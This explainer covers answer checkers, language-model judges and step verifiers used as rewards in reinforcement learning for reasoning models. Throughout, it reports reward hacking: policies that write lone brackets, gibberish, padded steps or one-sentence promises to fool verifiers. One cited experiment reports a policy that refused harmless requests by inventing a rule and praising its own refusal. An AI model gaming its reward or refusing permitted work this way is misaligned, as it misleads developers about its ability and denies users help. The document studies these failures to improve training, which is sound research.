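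Choosing a checker from this table would be a mistake. The crudest method scores highest, but Xin scored each configuration only on the forms of answer it is meant to handle. The text clean-up code isn't meant to handle sets or unreduced fractions, and it rejected every one Xin tried. Math-Verify's LaTeX configuration accepted all the unreduced fractions. The percentages also weight every rewrite equally, though a real policy may rarely put a line break after its answer. Xin calls the LaTeX configuration the library's default, but Hugging Face describes a default that extracts both LaTeX and plain expressions, and recommends using the two together for model output. A user who follows that advice may well get different results.

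The spread from 53.8 to 95.2 percent means that "we used Math-Verify" is too vague for anyone to reproduce the rewards or benchmark scores. The spread isn't an estimate of how much reward a training run would lose.

### Wrong answers that pass

Xin also found a rule that accepts wrong answers with perfect regularity. The configuration that tries text, then numbers, then SymPy treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01 percent. This is a reasonable way to match 0.333333 with 1/3. For whole numbers, it goes wrong as they get larger:

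| Reference | Answer | Difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 0.1% | Rejects |
| 9,000 | 9,001 | 0.011% | Rejects |
| 10,000 | 10,001 | 0.01% | Accepts |
| 524,288 | 524,289 | 0.0002% | Accepts |

In the audit, this checker rejected all 1,081 off-by-one answers to references below 10,000 and accepted all 206 to references of 10,000 or more. The overall false-positive rate was 16 percent, but it depends on the share of large references in the test and would range from zero if all were below 10,000 to 100 percent if none were. When the reference is 2<sup>19</sup> (524,288), the checker accepts any whole number from 524,236 to 524,340, and 104 of those 105 are wrong.

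The other three configurations accepted no off-by-one answers, and the flaw is easy to fix by requiring an exact match when both numbers are integers. Xin's checker is a reference implementation, not a named product, but at least one publicly shared grading script uses the same tolerance. The flaw is unlikely to lead to reward hacking, because a policy can't exploit it without nearly solving the problem. However, off-by-one errors are common in counting problems, and the reward does not discourage them when the answer is large.

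Dropping units causes a similar problem. A checker that reduces "3 hours" to 3 would also reduce "3 minutes" to 3 and treat the two answers as equal.

A rule can fail even when it only has to extract a letter. A helper function in AReaL, a reinforcement learning framework from inclusionAI, converts a multiple-choice answer to capitals, searches for the letters A to E standing alone, and keeps the last one. Given "B, because it is a prime", it would capitalise the article "a" and return A. The policy would then receive the reward only if the reference answer is A, even though it chose B.

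### Fitting the problems to the checker

A developer can choose problems that suit the checker instead of improving it. DeepSeek left proofs out of its mathematics data because it is hard to tell whether they are correct. All 22,000 of its science questions were multiple choice, with four to eight options.

Multiple-choice answers are easy to match by rule, but a policy can often earn the reward by guessing. If it guesses at random among four options in each of 16 rollouts, the chance that at least one rollout earns the reward is 1 − 0.75<sup>16</sup>, or about 99 percent. With eight options it is still about 88 percent. GRPO therefore almost always has a lucky guess to reinforce, even when the policy cannot answer the question.

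ByteDance's *Seed1.5-Thinking* took the opposite approach. It turned multiple-choice questions into ones with short written answers, and changed some mathematics problems so that the answer would be an integer. There are few ways to write an integer, and it is much harder to guess than a multiple-choice answer. If the possible answers run from 0 to 999, 16 random guesses include the right one about 1.6 percent of the time.

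But rewriting a problem can introduce new errors. Suppose the answer is (3 + √5)/2. The rewritten problem might ask for the answer in the form (a + √b)/c and then for a + b + c, which is 10. But (6 + √20)/4 is the same number and gives 30, so the problem also has to specify the simplest form. Even then, a policy that wrongly arrives at (2 + √6)/2 still gets 10. The checker can compare integers without error, but a matching integer is a slightly worse test of whether the policy solved the original problem.

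The larger problem with matching by rule is that it excludes proofs, explanations and most questions whose natural answer is a phrase. Xu and colleagues note that developers often leave problems with such answers, or with complicated LaTeX, out of both training and evaluation. They also found that models trained on easily checked answers did poorly on questions whose answers are hard to check. An evaluation that leaves out the same questions as the training data won't reveal this weakness.

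## Having a language model reason about the final answer

A language model used as a judge can compare answers that string-matching code can't, such as two different phrases with the same meaning. It takes the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer as input, and outputs yes or no for whether the two answers match.

A judge sometimes needs to see the question to tell whether an answer is correct. If the reference is "3 hours" and the policy answers "3", the answer is complete only if the question asked for a number of hours. But including the question lengthens the prompt, which gives a small model more chances to make a mistake. *From Accuracy to Robustness* left the question out for judges without special training, to keep them from overthinking the comparison.

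Unlike a direct judge, which gives its verdict immediately, a reasoning judge first writes out how the two answers compare. In the same paper, a small DeepSeek reasoning model multiplies 45 by π/180, gets the reference answer of π/4, and accepts the 45° that a rule-based checker had rejected. A reasoning judge needs enough output tokens to work through the comparison. When *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) limited judges to eight tokens of output, the reasoning models never reached a valid verdict.

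Much of a judge's accuracy comes from the reference answer. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), an unrelated benchmark with the same name, tested judges on 2,000 responses, half of them correct. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model judged 95.8 percent of the responses correctly with the reference answer in the prompt and 78.9 percent without it. Random guessing would score 50 percent. A judge with no reference has to solve the problem itself or go by how convincing the solution looks.

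### ByteDance's two judges

ByteDance's simpler judge, Seed-Verifier, follows principles that people wrote. It accepts an answer that is mathematically equivalent to the reference, even if the two look different.

Seed-Thinking-Verifier writes a detailed comparison of two answers before giving its verdict on whether they match. ByteDance trained it by treating judging as another verifiable task, alongside mathematics problems. The verifier earns a reward when its verdict agrees with the correct one, which must already be known. This reward has the same weakness as any check on a final answer, because bad reasoning that happens to reach the right verdict also earns it.

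According to *Seed1.5-Thinking*, the reasoning judge reduced three weaknesses of Seed-Verifier. A policy could exploit loopholes in Seed-Verifier to earn rewards without understanding the problem, and ByteDance argues that detailed reasoning makes this harder. Seed-Verifier also judged pairs like 2<sup>19</sup> and 524288 inconsistently, and it failed on some unusual cases that needed closer analysis.

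ByteDance's accuracy figures are relevant to the unusual cases, but they don't show that the reasoning judge is harder for a policy to exploit, which would require comparing training runs. It's also unclear which judge supplied the rewards. ByteDance names Seed-Verifier as the judge for mathematics and science problems in the report's section on training data, but in the section on rewards it calls the reasoning judge's precise rewards crucial for giving the policy strong reasoning abilities.

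ByteDance acknowledges that the reasoning uses "a significant amount of GPU resources". In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used 32 GPUs to train each policy and another 32 to run its reasoning judge. One of their judges, with 8 billion parameters, wrote an average of 982 tokens per verdict. At that length, judging a training step of 1,024 problems with eight rollouts each would take about eight million tokens.

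### How judges do on fixed tests

Yan and colleagues wanted to know how small a judge could be, since smaller judges make training faster. They also built a harder test from 1,000 responses on which five strong models had split three to two. At least two people labelled each response.

| Judge | Standard test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 81.1% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 92.0% | 72.4% |
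| Qwen3, 8 billion | 94.0% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 95.8% | 71.8% |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 72.6% |
| Rejecting every answer | 50.0% | 70.9% |

The make-up of the two tests explains the last row. On the hard test, 709 of the 1,000 responses are wrong, so a program that rejected every response would do about as well as GPT-4o but be useless for training. Even so, beyond 4 billion parameters, a larger Qwen3 judge scores little better on the standard test and no better on the hard one.

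Judges made many of their errors by misunderstanding what the question required. They rejected lists that had the correct values in a different order, and unsimplified expressions that were equal to the reference.

A developer can also train a model specifically to judge. *xVerify* (2025) describes a family of such judges, which give their verdicts directly. The training data, which GPT-4o and human annotators labelled in several rounds, consists mostly of long responses by reasoning models to difficult questions. In the paper's own tests, even the smallest xVerify model, with half a billion parameters, beat every other method except GPT-4o.

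Li and colleagues compared these specialised judges with general models on 3,989 expert-level questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. When judges read the full response and had to answer briefly, the largest xVerify model judged 91 percent of responses correctly, compared with 84 percent for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. But the Qwen model accepted 94 percent of the correct answers, whereas xVerify accepted only about 85 percent. About 45 percent of the responses were correct, which implies that Qwen accepted roughly a quarter of the wrong answers and xVerify fewer than one in ten.

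A judge's recall depends heavily on the test. The 3-billion-parameter xVerify model accepted 57 percent of the correct mathematics answers in Li and colleagues' test, but at least 92 percent on each of four mathematics datasets in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. The two tests used different problems, and Li and colleagues gave the judge responses thousands of tokens long, while *From Accuracy to Robustness* gave it only the extracted answer.

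Accuracy on fixed tests helps when a developer uses a judge once, to filter training data. Yan and colleagues had a model write 64 solutions to each problem, kept the ones a judge accepted and fine-tuned a model on them. Filtering with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge gave better results on three mathematics benchmarks than with a less accurate 8-billion-parameter Llama judge. But the model that wrote the solutions was not learning from the judge's verdicts, and Yan and colleagues list reward hacking among the things their benchmark can't detect.

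### Consulting the judge only after a rejection

Rules rarely accept a wrong mathematics answer but reject a fair number of right ones, so a hybrid verifier applies the rule first and uses the judge to check only the answers the rule rejects. The policy gets the reward for any answer the rule accepts. This also saves computing power because the judge doesn't have to process answers that match easily.

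*From Accuracy to Robustness* measured a hybrid of Math-Verify and DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, with no special training as a judge. On one dataset, DeepscaleR, Math-Verify alone accepted 93.5 percent of the correct answers. The judge accepted about half of the correct answers that were left, so the hybrid's recall was

93.5 + 0.5 × 6.5 ≈ 96.8 percent

The judge alone accepted only 77.4 percent, because small models sometimes overthink easy comparisons. The hybrid gained recall but lost some precision, which fell from 99.5 to 98.6 percent. The share of accepted answers that were wrong therefore nearly tripled, from 0.5 to 1.4 percent.

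The researchers then used each verifier to train Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with GRPO. With the hybrid verifier, the model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks peaked at 57.3, compared with 55.0 for Math-Verify alone and 41.0 before training. Training for longer with the rule-based verifier did not bring the model's score up to the hybrid's peak. The judge added 25.7 percent to the training time.

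The 2.3-point gain is worthwhile, but it is a rough estimate because it compares the best checkpoints of two runs. About a third of the gain comes from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems and on which the score rose from 15.3 to 20.4.

Xu and colleagues built TinyV, a small model that does the same job in a hybrid verifier by rechecking rejected answers. They too report better final performance than with the baseline verifiers, and faster convergence.

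A hybrid does not make its judge harder to fool. The rule passes every nonsensical answer on to the judge, and an answer needs acceptance from only one of them to earn the reward. Li and colleagues instead recommend having a general model screen out clearly wrong answers before a specialised judge checks the rest. Requiring both models to accept an answer should reduce false positives, but either model could also reject a correct answer.

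### A better judge and a worse training run

An untrained judge had already improved training in the hybrid experiment, and the researchers then tried to improve the judge by fine-tuning it. They took 1,000 DeepscaleR problems and had a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model write eight responses to each. GPT-4o labelled whether each answer matched the reference. The 1.5-billion-parameter judge then wrote its own verdicts, with reasoning, and the researchers kept those that agreed with GPT-4o's labels. Removing duplicates left about 20,000 examples for fine-tuning.

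The resulting judge, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, raised precision from 68 to 73 percent and recall from 49 to 62 percent on the answers in the fixed test that Math-Verify had rejected. The researchers then put it into the hybrid verifier and trained Qwen2.5-7B again.

To see whether the policy was improving, they also recorded an oracle reward. At each checkpoint, the policy answered 1,000 sampled training problems and GPT-4o judged the answers. The training reward and the oracle reward stayed close for about 450 iterations. Then the training reward rose sharply while the oracle reward fell steeply. Accuracy on the benchmarks fell too, and the run collapsed.

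The policy had mostly stopped giving answers. It wrote either a single character or a long string of gibberish, and the judge accepted both. In one case the reference answer was 0.3 and the policy's whole answer was an opening curly bracket. In its reasoning, the judge treated the bracket as the set {0.3}, taking the 0.3 from the reference answer. It then argued that a set containing one number is equivalent to that number and concluded that the answers matched.

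The same thing happened on two other datasets. On Skywork-OR1, the rewards separated at about step 400. On the general science questions of WebInstruct-Verified, they separated after about 200 steps, and the gap grew to about 0.2. The table shows the best score from each run:

| Verifier used in training | DeepscaleR | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
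| Math-Verify alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Hybrid, untrained DeepSeek judge | 57.3 | not run | not run |
| Hybrid, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |
| Hybrid, general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |

The first two columns of scores are averages over the six mathematics benchmarks, and the last is a score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. These are the best scores, so they don't show the collapse. The final DeepscaleR checkpoint was much worse than the one that scored 55.6. On general science, even the best checkpoint was slightly worse than the untrained policy.

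The researchers also tried the 3-billion-parameter xVerify model, which writes no reasoning, in the same hybrid on DeepscaleR. At every checkpoint they report, up to step 550, the training reward was within 0.004 of the oracle reward, and the gap did not grow. The policy's AIME 2024 score rose from 6.9 at step 50 to 21.7 at step 550, slightly higher than any other AIME score the paper reports for training on DeepscaleR.

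### Does reasoning protect the judge or expose it?

The xVerify result casts some doubt on ByteDance's claim that detailed reasoning makes hacking harder. ByteDance doesn't explain why reasoning would have this effect, but one plausible reason is that a judge that has to work through the comparison is more likely to notice that something is wrong. The 45° example shows how this can help with honest answers.

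*From Accuracy to Robustness* argues instead that reasoning makes a judge easier to mislead. Unlike a direct judge, a reasoning judge writes a passage of text before its verdict, and the policy's answer can influence all of it. One early misreading, such as treating a bracket as a set, can lead to the wrong conclusion. The paper also suggests that training a judge only to separate right answers from wrong ones makes it ignore irrelevant features of the text, while training it to write reasoning gives it more chances to pick up misleading patterns.

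The bracket example fits this account well. The gibberish fits it less well. In the example the paper prints, the judge only repeats the gibberish before declaring the answers equivalent, so the error comes more from a lack of reasoning than from reasoning that misled the judge.

The comparison between R1-Distill-Verifier and xVerify can't isolate the effect of written reasoning, because the xVerify model is also twice as large and was trained on a different dataset. R1-Distill-Verifier learned to judge from genuine attempts by a strong model, so its training included no empty or meaningless answers.

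The other hybrid in the table, general-verifier, is even better evidence that written reasoning alone is not enough to ruin a training run. It is also a fine-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter judge that writes out its reasoning, yet it beat Math-Verify on all three datasets. In describing the Skywork-OR1 runs, the paper mentions reward hacking only for R1-Distill-Verifier.

It would also be wrong to conclude that direct judges are safe. Liu and colleagues trained policies on general requests such as writing an essay, which have no reference answer. A large open model from OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b, served as the "gold" judge, whose scores the experiment treated as the truth. The researchers fine-tuned smaller judges to imitate its scores from 0 to 9, used those judges as rewards and had the gold judge score the resulting policies. The middle column below shows how closely each judge agreed with the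 gold judge on a fixed test, where 100 is perfect agreement:

| Judge used for rewards | Agreement | Gold judge's scores for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, 14 billion parameters | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| Direct, 14 billion, with grading criteria from the gold judge | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| Reasoning, 4 billion, first trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
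| Reasoning, 8 billion, first trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

Every direct judge, whatever its size, led to severe reward hacking, even though the best of them agreed with the gold judge slightly more often than either of the successful reasoning judges did. Judges that learned to reason only through reinforcement learning failed in the same way, so reasoning alone wasn't enough to prevent hacking. ByteDance's brief description of its judge mentions only training on judging as a verifiable task, which sounds closer to the reasoning judges that failed. But ByteDance's judge has a reference answer, so it is harder for the policy to mislead.

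More reasoning also appeared to help. Liu and colleagues compared 8-billion-parameter judges that wrote 43, 200 and 982 tokens on average. Policies trained with the 43-token judge showed the worst reward hacking, and those trained with the 982-token judge got the highest gold scores.

What the policies wrote undermines this apparent support for ByteDance. The Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had learned to refuse harmless requests. It invented a rule that forbade the request, then added a note praising its own refusal. The researchers read more than 100 responses and found this strategy throughout. The strategy also fooled the gold judge, even after the researchers rewrote the judge's instructions to warn against it. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the same policy scored 89.6 percent on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, just below OpenAI's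 o3 at 92.4 percent.

A reasoning judge can be harder to exploit than a direct one and still reward nonsense. The policy's scores from the gold judge improved slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then jumped, which suggests that the policy needed that long to learn the exploit. The xVerify results are encouraging, but that run stopped at step 550, so they don't show what would have happened in a longer run.

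Liu and colleagues' experiment also shows that an oracle reward is only as reliable as the oracle. If the judge and the oracle share a weakness, their rewards can rise together while the policy gets worse. GPT-4o detected the brackets and gibberish, so it was a good enough oracle for that run. The risk is greater when one model learned to judge from the other, as the experiment's reasoning judges did from the gold judge.

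### Larger judges and stronger policies

The simplest way to make a judge harder to fool is to use a larger model, which helps up to a point. *From Accuracy to Robustness* tested a range of judges on 13 kinds of nonsensical or manipulative answers. A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters accepted 6.2 percent of them on average, and the 72-billion-parameter version accepted 1.2 percent. But a judge's training can matter more than its size. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model specialised in mathematics accepted 12 percent, while the smallest xVerify model accepted only 0.1 percent. Even strong general-purpose models sometimes accept answers with no content when they act as judges.

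In Liu and colleagues' experiment, larger direct judges generally delayed reward hacking and let the policy reach a higher peak first, but they didn't prevent it. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured the effect of size more closely. Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 policies on grade-school mathematics problems. The judges had no special training and no reference answer, and they gave their verdict in a single word. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80 percent of correct answers at the start. These are some of the results for the smaller policy, which had half a billion parameters:

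| Judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 44.9% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 26.5% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 16.1% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28.2% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 26.8% | 89% | 21% |

The policy's accuracy on unseen problems was 33 percent before training, so none of these judges had improved it by step 150. The judges may not be the cause, because a reward based on the true answers didn't clearly improve this policy either. That reward did raise the accuracy of the larger policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, by 5.4 percentage points, while no judge clearly improved it.

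Within each family of models, the larger judge was harder to fool. But judges of similar size from different families differed widely. Late in training, the share of wrong answers accepted by the Qwen, Llama and OLMo judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ranged from 47 to 89 percent.

The answers that fooled Wang's judges were fluent solutions containing a mistake, not lone brackets. One correctly found that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted it. A string match against the reference answer would have caught the error. Wang's judges had no reference answer, so the figures don't measure how often a judge with one would be fooled.

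*From Accuracy to Robustness* reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek judge accepted an average of 12.3 percent of nonsensical answers in direct tests before fine-tuning, and 18.8 percent after. Yet no reward hacking appeared when the researchers trained a policy with the original judge. The paper suggests that the policy was too weak to exploit the judge's flaws, and warns that a stronger policy might.

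This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the same Qwen2.5-7B model found the flaws in the fine-tuned judge, and writing a single bracket takes no mathematical ability. Another possible explanation is the way GRPO compares rollouts. If a judge accepts a bracket 30 percent of the time, the bracket earns less than an ordinary attempt on a problem that the policy normally solves half the time, so training discourages it. But the bracket earns more on a problem that the policy almost never solves, so training makes it more likely. Whether the habit spreads could then depend on how often the judge accepts the bracket, how many problems are too hard for the policy and whether the policy ever tries a bracket. The paper doesn't test this.

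In Wang's experiment, the quality of the judge seems to have mattered more than its size advantage over the policy. A half-billion-parameter policy needed about 17 steps to push the false-positive rate of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, six times its size, 30 percent of the way from its starting value to 100 percent. A larger policy needed about 45 steps to do the same to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, five times its size. If hacking got worse as the judge's advantage shrank, as one theory holds, the larger policy should have fooled its judge sooner.

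Wang's results cover only 12 pairings of policy and judge, which is too few to separate the two effects statistically. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so the experiment can't show what happens when a policy becomes much more capable than its judge. It does show that a weak policy can fool a judge. The smaller policy could solve only a third of the test problems, but it still got the weakest judges to accept nearly every wrong answer.

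## Checking the steps of the solution

A step verifier scores each step of a solution, usually between 0 and 1. It should catch the mistake in a solution that reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the sixes. String matching and answer judges both accept that solution because its final answer is right. The verifier learns from examples of good and bad steps, which somebody has to label first.

### Labelling the steps

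The most direct way to check a solution's steps is to pay people to do it. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI had people mark each step of a model's solutions to competition mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral. The labelers stopped at the first mistake, so they never had to decide whether a valid deduction from a wrong result counts as correct. Their labels, about 800,000 in total, make up the public dataset PRM800K. Lightman and colleagues trained a verifier on these labels and used it to choose among finished solutions, but didn't train a policy against it.

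Human labels are expensive, and even careful labelers make mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20 percent of the labels in PRM800K are wrong.

*Math-Shepherd*, by Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), uses sampling instead of human readers to check each step. A language model continues the solution several times from that step, and code compares each final answer with the reference answer. In the simplest version, which *AdaptiveStep* (2025) also uses, the step counts as correct if any continuation reaches the right answer.

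This method needs only a reference answer, but it tests whether the model can still get the answer right rather than whether the step is valid. Suppose a step is wrong, but each continuation has a 10 percent chance of recovering from the error or guessing the answer. With eight continuations, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9<sup>8</sup>, or about 57 percent, so the wrong step will probably get a good label. On hard problems, a valid step can get a bad label. If each continuation from it has a 5 percent chance of succeeding, the chance that all eight fail is 0.95<sup>8</sup>, or about 66 percent.

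The struck-out sixes are an even worse case. Once the policy has written 1/4, nearly every continuation will end with 1/4, so sampling would label the cancellation as correct. A verifier trained on such labels could miss the same errors as a string match. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes one remedy, basing labels on a consensus between the sampled continuations and a language model that judges the step.

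Checking a solution step by step also requires deciding where each step ends. *AdaptiveStep* uses the model's confidence to place the divisions. *VeriGate* splits the response at blank lines, so the policy controls how many steps its solution has, which matters once the scores are used as a reward.

### Adding the scores or taking the lowest

The simplest way to turn step scores into a reward is to add them up. Developers have also taken the lowest score, reasoning that one bad step spoils a solution, or multiplied the scores. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are correct, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct.

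Here is how the three methods treat four responses to one problem. The scores are invented, apart from the 0.13 for a meaningless step:

| Response | Step scores | Sum | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| Wrong solution | 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 0.11 |
| Wrong solution plus ten meaningless steps | 0.9, 0.2, 0.6, then 0.13 ten times | 3.0 | 0.13 | almost 0 |
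| One sentence promising to solve the problem | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

When the scores are added, ten meaningless steps make the wrong solution score higher than the correct one, and the policy can keep adding steps to raise the total further. Taking the lowest score removes this incentive, because an extra step can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged. The same is true of the product if no score is above 1, but the product also penalises long correct solutions. For example, twenty steps at 0.95 each have a product of about 0.36.

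In an early experiment, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with PPO. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, plus the scores that a step verifier gave to the steps. The model learned to write many short steps, some just a word or an emoji. In one response to a question about a number sequence, the verifier gave 0.13 to a step that read "Step nothing", and the whole response earned 146.42. The model ended up less accurate than one trained on the correct-answer reward alone.

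Gao and colleagues proposed two fixes, and both stabilised training. The first subtracts a threshold from each step's score and caps the result at zero, so it penalises bad steps without rewarding good ones. With a threshold of 0.9, each meaningless step in the table would receive a penalty of 0.77. The second uses the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps as the reward, so most of the terms cancel when the algorithm adds them.

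A policy can exploit a sum of step scores even when bad steps have negative scores. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained such a step verifier on PRM800K. When its scores were summed, the policy learned to write the planning that usually opens a solution, which scored well, and to leave out the calculations, which might contain mistakes. Training collapsed almost immediately.

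Part of the trouble is how a sum distributes credit. Suppose a response has three steps, with scores of 0.8, −0.5 and 0.4. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each step gets credit for its own score and for everything that follows:

| Step | Score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads towards the mistake | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.5 |
| Makes the mistake | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
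| Builds on the mistake | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

Before the algorithm subtracts a baseline, summing the step scores encourages both the step that led to the mistake and the step that built on it. Cheng and colleagues' method gives the lowest score to every step up to and including the worst one, and zero to the steps after it. The worst step therefore determines the credit for the whole response, and that credit no longer grows with the number of steps.

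But the last row of the first table shows how a policy can exploit the minimum. A response that only promises to solve the problem contains no mistake, while any attempt to solve it risks a lower score. Using the minimum therefore solves the problem of padding but increases the incentive to write nothing. Cheng and colleagues did see policies reduce their solutions to a single step or to no steps at all.

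### Why DeepSeek gave them up

*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) lists step verifiers among its unsuccessful attempts, for three reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and people can't label enough examples. Finally, DeepSeek found that a learned step verifier inevitably leads to reward hacking, and that retraining it takes additional resources. DeepSeek still considered step verifiers useful for ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, but not useful enough to justify the extra computation in large-scale training.

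Cheng and colleagues' results, published three months later, suggest that "inevitably" was too strong. They trained three Qwen models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. When they used the minimum of the step scores instead of the sum, step scores alone performed about as well as final-answer rewards and took 30 percent as many training steps. Adding a small amount of final-answer checking (which they describe as 10 percent verifiable rewards) further reduced hacking and produced their best model, which averaged 53.3 percent on five mathematics benchmarks.

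These were short runs with small models, and DeepSeek was worried about large-scale training, so the two results don't really conflict. Gupta and Joshi also cite evidence that a step verifier becomes less accurate as training proceeds if nobody updates it. A longer run therefore gives the policy more time to find flaws in a verifier whose accuracy is falling.

### Step verifiers in training

*VeriGate* provides a widely quoted example of what can go wrong. Its researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on a set of mathematics problems with several different rewards. The step scores came from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a 7-billion-parameter step verifier. These are the resulting accuracies on two benchmarks, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH-500 (competition problems):

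| Reward | 1.5B policy: GSM8K | 1.5B policy: MATH-500 | 7B policy: GSM8K | 7B policy: MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer, checked by rule | 71.1% | 39.8% | 92.3% | 61.7% |
| Product of step scores | 31.2% | 14.2% | 92.0% | 61.0% |
| Product of step scores, only when the rule rejects every rollout | 71.0% | 39.6% | not run | not run |
| VeriGate | 72.1% | 41.6% | 92.3% | 62.3% |

The two GSM8K scores that Gupta and Joshi report, 71.11 and 31.16, belong to separate models, one trained on each reward. They write the result as an arrow from the first score to the second, which could be misread as a fall during training. The table in *VeriGate* has no score for the untrained policy, so it doesn't show how much training on the step scores reduced accuracy, but a gap of 40 points leaves little doubt that the step scores were a bad reward.

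The larger policy was barely affected. Its size could explain this, but so could two differences in training. The researchers updated all the weights of the small policy but only a small set of added weights in the large one, and they let the large policy write responses four times as long. The result therefore doesn't show that bigger policies are safer.

The choice of step verifier also mattered. With the weaker *Math-Shepherd* verifier used in the same way, and apparently the same small policy, MATH-500 accuracy was 36.2 percent. The stronger verifier, which was better at checking fixed solutions, worked much worse as a reward here.

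VeriGate uses step scores only as a fallback. If the rule accepts some rollouts for a problem and rejects others, the reward comes from the rule alone. If the rule rejects them all, its rewards would give GRPO no training signal, so VeriGate uses the step scores instead. Before training, the small policy failed every attempt on 45.6 percent of the problems.

Step scores can be useful, even when flawed, on problems the policy consistently fails. The researchers also trained the small policy only on such problems. It scored 20.0 percent on MATH-500 with the rule as the reward, 36.4 percent with the product of step scores, and 35.0 percent with VeriGate. The rule is a weak baseline here because it rejects nearly every answer, which gives the policy little to learn from. Still, the product of step scores beat the rule on most benchmarks, although it had failed badly as a reward on the whole dataset.

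The policy was also exploiting the verifier in these runs. With the product as the reward, the step scores rose quickly while the share of correct answers stayed nearly flat. The researchers then had the *Math-Shepherd* verifier score the responses as a second opinion:

| Reward used in training | Score from the training verifier | Score from the second verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Product of step scores | 0.508 | 0.033 |
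| VeriGate | 0.201 | 0.142 |

The product-trained policy had learned a pattern that only one of the two verifiers rewarded. Its wrong but high-scoring responses tended to be longer, with more steps and more of the stock words found in structured solutions.

*VeriGate* includes a proof that its method blocks one kind of hacking. For each step, the method adds up the scores of that step and all later ones, then compares the totals within the group. Adding the same amount to every total, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the advantages. But padding a solution with extra steps can still raise the advantages of its early steps. For example, if one wrong solution has two steps, another has four, and every step scores 0.9, the first step of the longer solution has an advantage of about 1.72 and the first step of the shorter one about −0.16, although the steps are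 equally good. The gate limits this harm to problems on which every rollout fails.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model using only step scores, with no check of the final answer. The problems came from the 2024 AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition. In one run, a small Skywork step verifier estimated the chance of success after each step, and its last estimate was the reward. This reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded about 4 percent.

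To find out how much of the gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues took the trained policy's responses to the 2025 problems, rephrased them without changing the mathematics, and scored them again:

| Responses to the 2025 problems | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, rephrased | 0.472 |

Training raised the reward by 0.395, and rephrasing lowered it by 0.169, or 43 percent of the gain. Accuracy on the training problems hardly changed, so most of the remaining 57 percent was probably also reward for wrong solutions. The 43 percent measures how much of the gain depended on wording, for one small verifier and one small policy, and it understates how much of the gain was hacking.

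A test on fixed solutions would not have revealed this weakness. Rephrasing ordinary solutions lowered a larger Skywork verifier's score by only 0.02 on average. The comparison isn't exact because the two verifiers differ in size, but it suggests that training produced wording that affects the score much more than the wording of ordinary solutions does.

Tiwari and colleagues' second run used the same Qwen step verifier as *VeriGate*, with the lowest step score as the reward. The reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero. By then, the policy was answering every problem with a single sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step.

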